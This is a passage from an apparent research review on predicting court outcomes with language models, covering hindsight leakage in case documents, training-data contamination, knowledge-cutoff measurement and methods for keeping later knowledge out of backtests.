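Tippett and colleagues made predictions from the parties' own briefs in 444 federal cases. In each case, one side, almost always the employer, had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Judges granted 76% of these requests. The team predicted whether each brief was on the winning side, mostly from the earlier cases it cited. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

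| Information used | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| Only which side filed the brief | 0.481 |
| Best combination of citation measures | 0.477 |
| The 100 most informative citations | 0.401 |
| Counts of all citations | 0.152 |
| Citation measures, only briefs requesting summary judgment | 0.177 |
| Citation measures, only briefs opposing it | 0.189 |

The best model did no better than always predicting that whoever asks for summary judgment wins. Tippett and colleagues are impressed that citations alone could match this rule, and conclude that good legal research matters. A simpler explanation is that employers and workers cite different cases, so the citations reveal who filed the brief. Citation counts predicted the filing side much better (0.450) than the winner (0.152). The results in the last two rows, which exclude this clue, suggest that briefs contain a modest amount of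 information about who will win.

Even these scores may reflect some later knowledge. One of the main measures is how often other briefs citing the same cases won, and its definition does not exclude later briefs. The lawsuits date from 2007 to 2018, so the forecast for a 2008 brief could draw on rulings made ten years later.

### Predicting which facts a court will find

In most trials, the parties disagree about what happened, and deciding this is a large part of the judge's work. A model that receives the judge's findings already has part of the decision. Liu and colleagues therefore have a language model first predict the facts from the plaintiff's claims and both sides' evidence, then use those predicted facts to help predict the ruling.

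The test covered 657 Chinese civil cases with about 1,630 claims. For each claim, the model predicted whether the court would support it fully, partly or not at all. Always answering "fully" would have been right 39% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the four general-purpose models, all from 2024.

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Facts found by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
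| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Chinese) | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.2% |

On average, models scored 3.7 points higher with the judge's facts than with the evidence, and using predicted facts recovered 1.4 of those points. The model derives the predicted facts from the same evidence, so they contain no new information, and that part of the gap must come from how well the models process the material. Two smaller models trained on legal text scored below 39% with every kind of input.

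The judge's findings added 5.9 points where the defendant had submitted no evidence but only 2.3 points where the defendant had submitted some, even though findings should matter most when the two sides' evidence conflicts. In the one-sided cases, the findings perhaps reveal whether the judge believed the plaintiff, which a list of uncontested evidence cannot.

In the "evidence only" column, the models still received the judge's description of the evidence, not the documents that the parties filed, so their predictions were not true forecasts. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the claims and evidence from the finished judgments, and legal experts discarded judgments that described the evidence too vaguely. The real drop in accuracy from judgments to filings could therefore be larger than 3.7 points.

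### Lost leakage or lost information

Accuracy usually falls when a model has to work from earlier documents, but Watson and colleagues point out that the loss of hindsight may explain only part of the drop. The early text lacks the clues that come from knowing the result, but it may also lack legitimate information that the judge later used.

Both causes probably contribute to the drop at the European Court of Human Rights. The early document gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also covers the government's response. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) is a website that forecasts the court's rulings from these early documents. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that the site's users must allow for the partial account behind each forecast.

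Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that judgments help prediction because they are longer. They cut the middle out of each judgment's facts until it was about as long as the early document, and the support vector machine's scores barely changed. They took this as a sign that the ruling affects how the court writes the facts. But a shortened judgment still contains material from both sides, so the test does not separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of information missing from the early document.

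A study by Branting and colleagues shows how much later information can help. The study tried to predict whether a US bar association would investigate a complaint against a lawyer. The text of the complaint gave a weighted F1 of at most 0.52, and adding the allegation codes assigned by intake staff raised the best score to 0.70. The staff assigned those codes after reading the complaint, so some of the gain may come from real information, and some may reflect their own view of whether the complaint deserved an investigation.

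Fischhoff's design suggests a way to separate the two effects. Researchers would collect the complete file from both sides of several hundred pending cases and have legally trained writers summarize each one before the ruling. After the ruling, similar writers would summarize the same files at the same length, knowing the result but under instructions not to reveal it. A model would then train and be tested on each kind of text separately. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

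| Text | Material behind it | Writer knew the result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's account | One side | No | 66% |
| Blind summary | Both sides' files | No | 73% |
| Informed summary | Both sides' files | Yes | 84% |

Here, 7 of the 18 points would come from fuller information and 11 from hindsight. If there were 500 cases, and the two kinds of summary led to predictions that differed in correctness on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, so the test could detect an effect of this size. A third group of writers could be told a false result. If the model's predictions then shifted toward it, only the writers' beliefs could have caused the shift.

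The hard part is keeping the first group of writers blind to the ruling. Human writers can work while the case is pending, and the researchers can lock the summaries until the court rules. A language model would be much cheaper, but if its training data included the ruling, it would not be blind even if the prompt left out the result.

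## Language models that have already seen the outcome

A language model may have learned how a court ruled from its training data, even if nothing in the prompt mentions the ruling. Researchers call this form of leakage contamination. It did not affect the older statistical models, which used only the coded facts of each case.

### How a ruling enters the weights

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If the text includes a news story about the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, these adjustments make the model a little more likely to give the correct result after a mention of the case.

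A language model may retain almost nothing from one story, but an important ruling appears in the opinion, news reports, law firm newsletters and encyclopedias. Later judgments repeat it too, because judges often cite a case together with its holding, the legal rule it established. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports earlier findings that models memorize more as they get larger and as a text appears more often in the training data.

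Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) write in *Large Legal Fictions* that developers are known to train language models on American case law, which is in the public domain. They questioned four models from 2023 about Supreme Court cases and found that the answers were most accurate for heavily cited cases and least accurate for the oldest and newest ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) similarly reports that models had memorized European Court of Human Rights cases, especially much-discussed ones. A model is therefore more likely to have memorized the outcomes in a backtest on famous cases than in one on obscure cases.

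A benchmark from October 2026 suggests how large the effect could be. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases, as summarized on Oyez, and asked a yes-or-no legal question about each. Every case had a dissent. Without information about any justice, the models matched the Court's answer 91% of the time on average, from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5. Divided cases are normally hard to predict. The boosted trees of Kaufman and colleagues got only 66–73% of the 5–4 and 6–3 decisions right.

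The Court had decided all of these cases by June 2025 and the models date from 2026, so memory is a likely explanation. But some Oyez summaries may also contain hindsight, and the newer models may be better at legal reasoning. Zheng and colleagues were testing whether a description of a justice's legal philosophy helps a model predict that justice's answer, not whether models can forecast decisions. They withheld the justices' names so that the models could not rely on what they knew about each one, but a model can still identify a case from its facts.

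### Why a stated cutoff is not enough

The obvious precaution is to test a model only on rulings issued after its stated knowledge cutoff. This is much better than ignoring the problem, but the stated date can be wrong, and even a correct date may not guarantee that the model hasn't seen the outcome.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which a model's average score dropped sharply. The table compares these dates with the cutoff the developer states and the cutoff the model gives when asked.

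| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most worrying model in the table for a forecasting test. Its second drop came seven months after the stated cutoff, which suggests that its training data covered some events in between. Pęzik and colleagues think models with two drops may have acquired knowledge at different stages of training. After the main stage, developers train a model further on instructions and examples of good answers, some of which may be more recent.

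The opposite error, in which a model's knowledge ends before the stated date, does not contaminate a forecast, but it makes contamination harder to measure. If a researcher compares gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on cases decided before and after July 2024, the earlier group includes about ten months of cases for which the model probably has little information.

A model's training data could also include a prominent ruling from the month after its measured cutoff date, because that date shows only when the model's average knowledge of the news falls. Refusals make this harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after December 2024, but a model may refuse because its developer trained it to be cautious about recent events, even if its training data covers them. That information could still influence a forecast.

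Developers of closed models usually do not disclose their training data, and they can update an online model after releasing it. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the release date sets a firm limit on how recent the training data can be only for models whose weights are public. Even a model with public weights may find the ruling online if it has a search tool.

For an honest forecast, a model's training data has to end before the forecast date, not just before the ruling. Suppose a researcher asks a model to forecast the tariff case as of 1 November 2025, before oral argument, and the model's training data ends in December. The data cannot include the February ruling, but it may include reports that the government's odds on Kalshi fell by 20 points after the argument.

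### Asking with only the case name

The simplest way to look for contamination is to remove everything from the prompt that would help a model work out the result. Dahl and colleagues gave models only the name and citation of a case and asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed. They left out cases with mixed results, such as partial reversals, so the question had only two possible answers. The models still made frequent errors. These models are now three years old, so their errors are not evidence that current models have not memorized the same outcomes.

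The accuracy of such answers has to be compared with the accuracy of always answering "reverse", which requires no memory. Dahl and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked models whether real cases existed. The models did well partly because they tended to say yes, as the researchers showed by also asking about invented cases.

A case name also contains legitimate clues. In the Supreme Court the petitioner's name normally comes first, so *United States v. Smith* indicates that the government lost in the lower court and is asking for a reversal. If the government usually wins such cases, a model could beat the base rate without having been trained on the outcome. Cases decided after the model's release are a useful control, because their names contain the same kinds of clues but their outcomes cannot be in its training data.

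If a model given only the case name produces the right result far more often than the controls, it has almost certainly memorized some outcomes. Without such a gap, a longer prompt might still elicit memorized outcomes, because the facts, the lawyers' names or a phrase from a brief can match training text that the case name alone does not. The name-only test should therefore set a lower bound on how much a model has memorized.

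### Replacing names and citations

A second approach keeps the legal material but disguises the case. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) applies a version of this approach to CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. Each question contains a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model chooses the missing holding from five options.

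Arvin had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each passage, consistently replacing each case name with a plausible invented one and changing the numbers and courts in the citations. He told it to leave the legal reasoning, punctuation and sentence structure alone. GPT-4o then answered the original and rewritten questions. Its macro F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin took this as some assurance that GPT-4o was not relying on memory, but called the result "not conclusive".

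The caution is justified because the rewriting changed only about 10% of a typical passage, and a model could still recognize the rest. This would be a bigger problem in a Supreme Court forecast, where the facts are often distinctive. Renaming Learning Resources does not disguise a toy company's challenge to worldwide tariffs imposed under an emergency powers law. Changing those facts would disguise the case better but would also change the legal question.

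A large drop in accuracy would be ambiguous too. Anonymizing a case removes clues that could help the model recall the outcome, but it also removes the identities of the lower court and the parties, which a forecaster may legitimately use. The model that rewrites the case can accidentally damage the argument as well.

### The CaseHOLD tests of October 2026

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) repeated Arvin's test with newer models and added two variations. One removed the citation of the case whose holding was missing. The other gave the model only that citation, such as "In re Bernal, 207 F.3d 595 (9th Cir. 2000)", and the five options.

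Demir tested six ordinary language models and four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The table shows all four decision models and three of the ordinary models. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Original passage | Invented names and citations | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
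| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 86.2% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 63.1% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 73.8% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small | 73.4% | 67.7% | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

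The two strongest models picked the right holding more than 70% of the time when given only the citation. Clues in the citation, such as the court and the year, or the wording of the options may explain some of this. But these clues can hardly explain a score so far above chance, so the models must contain a good deal of information about the cases. Yet fictitious names and citations lowered the decision models' scores by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, and the ordinary models' scores by 2.0 to 5.7.

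The two results are compatible because most questions can be answered either from memory or from the passage. pplx-decider was right 87.7% of the time with the citation removed and 71.2% of the time with only the citation. These figures add up to 158.9%, so it must have answered at least 58.9% of the questions correctly under both conditions, and removing the citation does not lower the score on those questions. Memory can raise the score only on the 12.3% of questions that the model gets wrong without the citation, and the full passage raised it by just 2.4 points.

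Anonymization therefore measures how much a model's performance on a particular task depends on memorized text, not how much text it has memorized. Demir makes the same distinction and adds that these tests cannot show whether the passages were in the model's training data.

The small losses are also imprecise. Demir sampled 500 questions and kept the 406 whose rewritten passages passed an automatic check, so a loss of 0.5 to 2.2 points is only two to nine questions. Most of the discarded passages had changed too much in rewriting. The remaining questions may be slightly easier than the full set of 5,314, since GPT-4o-mini scored 70.7% on them and 67.4% on the full set.

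None of this is forecasting, because the cited court decided its case long ago and the judge who wrote the passage knew the holding. The judge chose words that lead up to that holding, so the passage strongly indicates the answer, and a model gains little from also remembering the case.

Briefs filed before a ruling are a much weaker guide to the outcome, so memory could matter far more. Suppose a model can predict 70% of outcomes from the briefs alone but remembers 95% of them. It would score about 95% on the original cases, and disguising them perfectly would lower its score by about 25 points. The small losses on CaseHOLD are no reason to expect small losses in a backtest of court forecasts.

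*Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) is even further from forecasting. Its models did not predict outcomes; they read finished opinions and sorted them by subject, such as criminal procedure or federal taxation. The best accuracy was 82.4% with 15 subjects and 62.4% with 279. Despite its title, the study did not test whether a model had seen an opinion before, and it often uses "memory" to mean how much text a model can process at once. A high score could come from recalling the opinion from training, from reading it, or from both.

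### Giving only a date

All of these tests assume that a model with no memory of the outcome would score at chance. The method in *Reading or Remembering?* addresses this weakness, though the paper concerns economic forecasts rather than courts. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a calendar quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of US economic growth for that quarter was above or below 2%.

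The researchers measured the answers by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score for "above" to a randomly chosen quarter with strong growth than to a randomly chosen quarter with weak growth. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. For comparison, they put the same questions to small models trained only on text from before a fixed date.

One of these small models, with training data ending in 2011, scored 0.64 over the whole period. Its training data could have included about half of the outcomes, but it still scored 0.59 on the 53 quarters whose results came out later. A model can score above 0.5 without memory of the outcome if, for example, it associates certain periods with strong growth. Seven ordinary open models released in 2024 scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The weakest of them scored only 0.02 higher than the small model, so its margin over 0.5 may not come from memory of the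 outcomes.

The main comparison used a series of small models, choosing for each question one whose training ended before the outcome was known. Together they scored 0.48, and six of the seven larger, ordinary models did clearly better. Another small model was trained on text up to the end of 2024, which could have included nearly all of the outcomes. It scored 0.64, and none of the seven was clearly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. The test therefore shows that the larger models have memorized which years had strong growth, but not that they have memorized more than a small model whose training text could also have included the outcomes.

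In a second set of questions, the models had to say whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. One set of models that could not have known the answers scored 0.79 on 31 questions. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain this score and drew no conclusion from the test.

A court version could give a model the argument date and docket number of a case and ask whether the Supreme Court reversed. Over a long period, a model would beat chance just by using the fact that the modern Court reverses more often than earlier Courts did. Testing models whose training data predates the decisions would show how much of the score comes from general patterns like this. But a single term has only about 60 cases, and the interest-rate test shows how misleading a small set of questions can be.

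Arunkumar and colleagues also checked a popular shortcut for detecting whether a model has seen a particular document. If even the words that the model predicted least well were fairly predictable, the document was supposedly in the training data. OLMo 2 is an open model with a searchable training collection, so the researchers could check directly whether it contained Federal Reserve documents by searching for distinctive 14-word passages from them.

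They found such passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. The most recent match was from November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. Among documents of the same type and year, the shortcut could not reliably separate those in the collection from those missing from it. It mostly picked up differences between periods and types of document. Court opinions also change in style over the decades, so the same problem could arise there. A direct search is more reliable, but it requires access to the training data, and a failed search does not rule out that the data contains a news report giving the result in other words.

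### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

The last test needs no special prompts and compares a model's accuracy on the same kind of documents for cases decided before and after its cutoff. If the model has memorized outcomes, it should be less accurate on the later cases. In Multi-Legal-Bench, for instance, every model was 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onward than on those up to 2023.

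But the cases may also have changed. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large the effect of such changes can be. It used about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, after Russia's annexation of Crimea; and 2022–2026, after the full-scale invasion. Within each period, Ovcharov trained models on the earliest 80% of the decisions and tested them on the most recent 10%. The models predicted whether the court had granted a claim fully, partly or not at all.

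| Training period (XLM-R Base model) | Macro F1, 2008–2013 cases | Macro F1, 2022–2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 46.9 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 60.3 |

The model trained on prewar cases scored 20.3 points lower on wartime cases than on prewar ones. Across the four models in the study, the drop ranged from 11.2 to 27.2 points. Forgetting cannot explain it, because Ovcharov trained the models on none of the test cases from either period. Ovcharov attributes the drop mainly to new legislation and martial law, which gave courts new grounds for dismissing claims. The wartime cases also seem to be harder. The model trained on wartime cases scored 60.3 on them, 6.9 points below the prewar model's score on prewar cases. The other 13 points or so of the prewar model's drop would then come from the mismatch between old training data and new cases.

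Some of the change may be in the courts' wording rather than the law. The models read the facts sections of finished judgments. A much simpler program that counts words scored 86.5 on the prewar cases, well above any of the four models, and Ovcharov suggests that it may have picked up explicit statements of the outcome. If courts changed such phrases during the war, a model that had learned the old ones would do worse even if the law stayed the same.

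Ovcharov's models are small and trained for one task, and few countries' courts have gone through such an upheaval. A general-purpose language model tested on the US Supreme Court would probably be less sensitive to the passage of time. But the Court's membership, mix of cases and reversal rate all change, so a drop of a few points after the training cutoff is weak evidence of contamination. A steady score doesn't rule out contamination either, because the later cases could be easier to predict, which would offset the loss of memorized outcomes.

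A second model can help separate the two explanations. Ovcharov points out in Multi-Legal-Bench that memory should produce a larger drop in models that could have seen only the older decisions than in models trained on text from both periods. A model that remembers both periods may score so well on each that it hides a change in difficulty, however. A cleaner comparison uses a model whose training ended before either period. With invented results, it might look like this:

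| Model | Cases from 2023 | Cases from 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data ends in 2024 | 90% | 74% | −16 points |
| Training data ends in 2022 | 76% | 71% | −5 points |

The older model could not have known either set of outcomes, so its five-point drop reflects harder or less familiar cases. The additional 11 points in the newer model's drop would estimate how much memory had helped it. This assumes that the change in cases affects both models equally, which is more plausible if they come from the same developer and are about the same size.

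Arunkumar and colleagues tried a related comparison with versions of the same small model that had different cutoffs. The difference in AUC between outcomes a version could have seen and those it could not ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every difference was within its margin of error. A comparison using Supreme Court cases would also be imprecise. With 60 cases in each period, and treating the errors as independent, the 11-point estimate in the table would have a margin of error of about 20 points. With 600 cases in each, the margin would be under seven points, but the Court takes about a decade to decide 600 cases.

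## Blocking later knowledge when testing on past cases

Researchers have tried four ways to keep later knowledge out of tests on past events: telling the model to ignore it, limiting web searches by date, training models only on text from before a given date, and checking each claim in a model's reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from questions about politics, business and share prices, but one study includes court cases.

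### Telling the model to ignore later events

The simplest remedy is to give the model an instruction such as "assume your knowledge ends on 31 December 2020". *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this makes a model's answer fit the earlier date. It worked about 82.5% of the time for questions directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, but 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody knew yet that a pandemic would delay them to 2021.

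In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the wording by having the model restate the date limit and recall relevant facts with their years before it answers. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking the model to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because it brought up later facts as it reasoned. These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. With the same basic instruction and scoring rule, GPT-4o succeeded 14.4% of the time in Gao and colleagues' test and 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' test, which used a filtered set of the questions.

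A forecast is harder to check than an answer about the Olympics, because nobody knows what probability the model would have given without its later knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared nine models' forecasts on two groups of questions. The models could have learned the outcomes of one group of 201 questions in training, while the other 276 resolved after every model's knowledge cutoff. The models did much better on the first group, and telling them to use only what was known before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap.

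Human forecasters had nearly the same Brier score on both groups, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the second group was not much harder. Li and colleagues also looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers those months, scored 0.136 on them, and GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models scored about the same on questions whose answers neither could have known.

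The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of widely reported events is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would probably work worst on the best-known Supreme Court cases, where contamination is also most likely.

### Searching with a date limit

Many backtests let the model search the web but use the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this kind of filter on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model check the pages for information from after that day.

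| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The figures for questions are high partly because 100 pages offer many chances for a leak. A forecasting tool that reads only the first few results would probably encounter fewer leaks. The language model's ratings also matched human annotators' ratings on only 76% of the 134 pages the annotators checked, although most disagreements were between neighboring ratings.

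El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get past the filter:

- **Updates.** A search dated November 2021 about North Korean missile tests returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.
- **Related articles.** The same search returned a 2016 article with a sidebar reporting a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
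- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 did not mention a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Court backtests face the same problems. Oyez, for instance, adds the result of a case to the page that describes its facts. The problems are probably worse for older cases. Later information appeared in about 46% of Google's results for questions from 2021 but only 27% for questions from 2025, because older pages have had more time to change.

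To measure the effect on forecasts, the team took 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read only pages with strong clues or the answer, and 0.242 when it read only clean pages. It scored 0.244 with no pages, so the clean pages hardly helped. The 0.108 score describes the worst-affected questions, not a typical backtest. But if a search tool greatly improves a model's score in a backtest, leakage is a likely reason.

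Even a search that returned only pages free of later information could favor the right answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that Google uses its current ranking system even when someone asks for results from 2022, so it may rank a page highly because of what happened later. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web instead, but they did not test this. For court cases, researchers can avoid much of the problem by giving the model the briefs directly, because the docket records each brief's filing date.

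### Models trained only on earlier text

For comparison, Arunkumar and colleagues used two series of small models with fixed training dates, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. Each series has a separate version for every year, so a researcher can forecast a 2018 case with the version whose training data ends in 2017.

The method depends on accurate dates for the training text. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some of ChronoGPT's documents may have the wrong publication date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead dated each web page by when a program saved it. The saved copy cannot contain anything written after that date, even if the page itself gives the wrong date.

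The example questions and answers used in the later stage of training also need screening, because they were often written recently by people or newer models. He et al. had GPT-4.1 screen these examples and kept only those it rated as certain to contain nothing from after 1999. Yan et al. had a newer model write questions and answers from each year's documents, using only words from the source document and simple connecting words.

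As a check, He and colleagues asked each version of ChronoGPT to complete a list of presidents. No version correctly named the winner of an election held after its training data ended. This is only weak evidence that later text was kept out, because several versions also missed presidents elected before their training data ended. The 2009 version, for example, did not name Barack Obama. A model that misses those presidents could also miss later ones, even if its training data included some later text.

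The main drawback is that the models are less capable. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built a larger series called PIT and compared the 2024 versions of all three series with Gemma 3, an ordinary open model. Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

| Model | Yearly versions | Parameters (billions) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | School science (ARC-Easy) |
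|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | 1.5 | 44% | 53% |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 | 53% | 52% |
| PIT | 2013–2024 | 4 | 72% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | none | 4 | 76% | 82% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. The first test supports this, but the second does not. Legal forecasting would be harder still. PIT and DatedGPT can handle only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at once, and ChronoGPT even fewer, so none could process a full Supreme Court brief at once. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the DatedGPT versions score 23–26%, about the same as guessing.

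Therefore, He and colleagues treat ChronoGPT's results as a lower limit on what an honest model could predict. A dated series can also show how much later knowledge helps. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT rate about 61,000 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. The version trained on data up to 2024 predicted the next day's returns better than versions whose training data ended the year before each headline. The same comparison would work for court decisions, but all three teams tested their models on share prices.

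### Dating and weighting each claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, use ordinary models and check the models' output for leaks. The model lists the facts behind its forecast and the date each became public, argues from those facts, and gives a probability. Each fact counts as one claim.

A language model sorts the claims into nine categories. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of justices, count as safe. The outcome and its consequences count as leaked. Other claims, such as those about events, statistics or articles, need a date check. If the date the model gave seems implausible, the program searches the web for the earliest date the information was public. A claim is leaked if that date falls after the forecast date.

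The search matters because models sometimes date claims too early. For a question dated 1 September 2018 about whether Elon Musk would face sanctions over a tweet, Qwen3.5-35B dated three claims about the settlement to late August. The search corrected the dates to 29 September. The check can also be too strict, because it treats a vague date as the last day it could mean. A claim dated "2023" counts as 31 December 2023, even if the information was public in January.

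A leaked claim does more harm if it drives the forecast, so Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by its Shapley value. This idea from game theory divides a joint result among the members of a team by averaging what each member adds over every order in which they could join. Here the members are claims. Let *v*(*S*) be how far a set of claims *S* moves the forecast from its value with no claims. With *n* claims, the Shapley value of claim *i* is

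φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain claim *i*. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total weight:

leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for a safe one. To calculate *v*, the program shows the forecasting model each set of claims and asks for a new forecast. Three claims form only eight sets, but 20 form more than a million. For more than eight claims, the program therefore estimates the values from a sample of at most 1,200 sets.

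Suppose a model forecasts the tariff case as of 1 November 2025 and lists three claims:

- **A:** The Federal Circuit ruled against the tariffs in August 2025.
- **B:** The 1977 statute does not mention tariffs.
- **C:** The government's odds on Kalshi fell by 20 points after oral argument.

Claim C is leaked, because the argument took place on 5 November. Suppose the model puts the chance of a government loss at 50% with no claims, 56% with A alone, 54% with B alone and 74% with C alone. The chance is 60% with A and B, 78% with A and C, 76% with B and C, and 80% with all three. The table shows how many percentage points each claim adds in each order.

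| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **5** | **3** | **22** |

The three values add up to 30, the full distance from 50% to 80%. The leakage rate is 22/30, or 73%, although only one of the three claims is leaked.

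### One hundred court cases

Zhang and colleagues also built TimeSPEC, a forecasting procedure that uses these checks. The model searches the web with a date limit and drafts a forecast, and a checker removes any leaked claims. If the checker finds any, the model searches again and writes a second draft, which the checker also examines. The model then makes its final forecast from the question and the remaining claims.

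They compared TimeSPEC with three simpler methods on 2,769 general forecasting questions, using three models. For the 827 questions that resolved after every model's knowledge cutoff, the leakage rate without web search was at most 0.6%, so the measure rarely detects leakage where there is none. Adding date-limited search without a checker raised the rate to 17–19%. Nearly all of that leakage must have come from the search results, which supports the findings of El Lahib and colleagues.

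In the legal test, Qwen3.5-35B forecast whether the petitioner would win in 100 cases, which the paper describes as recent Supreme Court cases. The forecast dates fell between oral argument and the ruling. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| Method | Score | Leakage rate | Cases in which the most influential claim was leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 0.815 | 11.7% | 17 |
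| Instruction and checker, no search | 0.813 | 5.6% | 7 |
| Instruction and date-limited search | 0.835 | 32.5% | 41 |
| TimeSPEC (search and checker) | 0.818 | 5.9% | 5 |

The leakage rate varies almost sixfold while the score barely changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that court prediction depends little on leaked knowledge, because precedents, statutes and the history of a case are available before the ruling. They contrast this with a test in which the model ranked shares by their returns during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the checker lowered the score on that test from 0.704 to 0.602.

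The paper's example of complete leakage is *Hargress v. Social Security Administration*. Joyce Hargress applied for disability benefits because of diabetes, tiredness and anxiety. The agency refused, finding that she could do unskilled desk work, and she appealed. The forecast date was 29 December 2017, and the court ruled against her on 27 February 2018.

With only the date instruction, the model gave Hargress a 0% chance. All five of its claims concerned the court's decision, so the leakage rate was 100%. The checker rejected all five, and the model wrote new ones about the agency's findings and the deference courts usually show them. Its forecast rose to 15%, with a leakage rate of zero. TimeSPEC also gave 15%. Date-limited search without a checker found records of the ruling, and the forecast was again 0%.

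Zhang and colleagues treat the first forecast as a memory of the ruling, but in one claim the model dated the decision to 11 January, more than six weeks too early, so it may have invented some of what it wrote. Since appeals courts usually affirm, an invented ruling would probably have matched the real outcome. The case also came from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, so at least one of the 100 "Supreme Court" cases was not a Supreme Court case.

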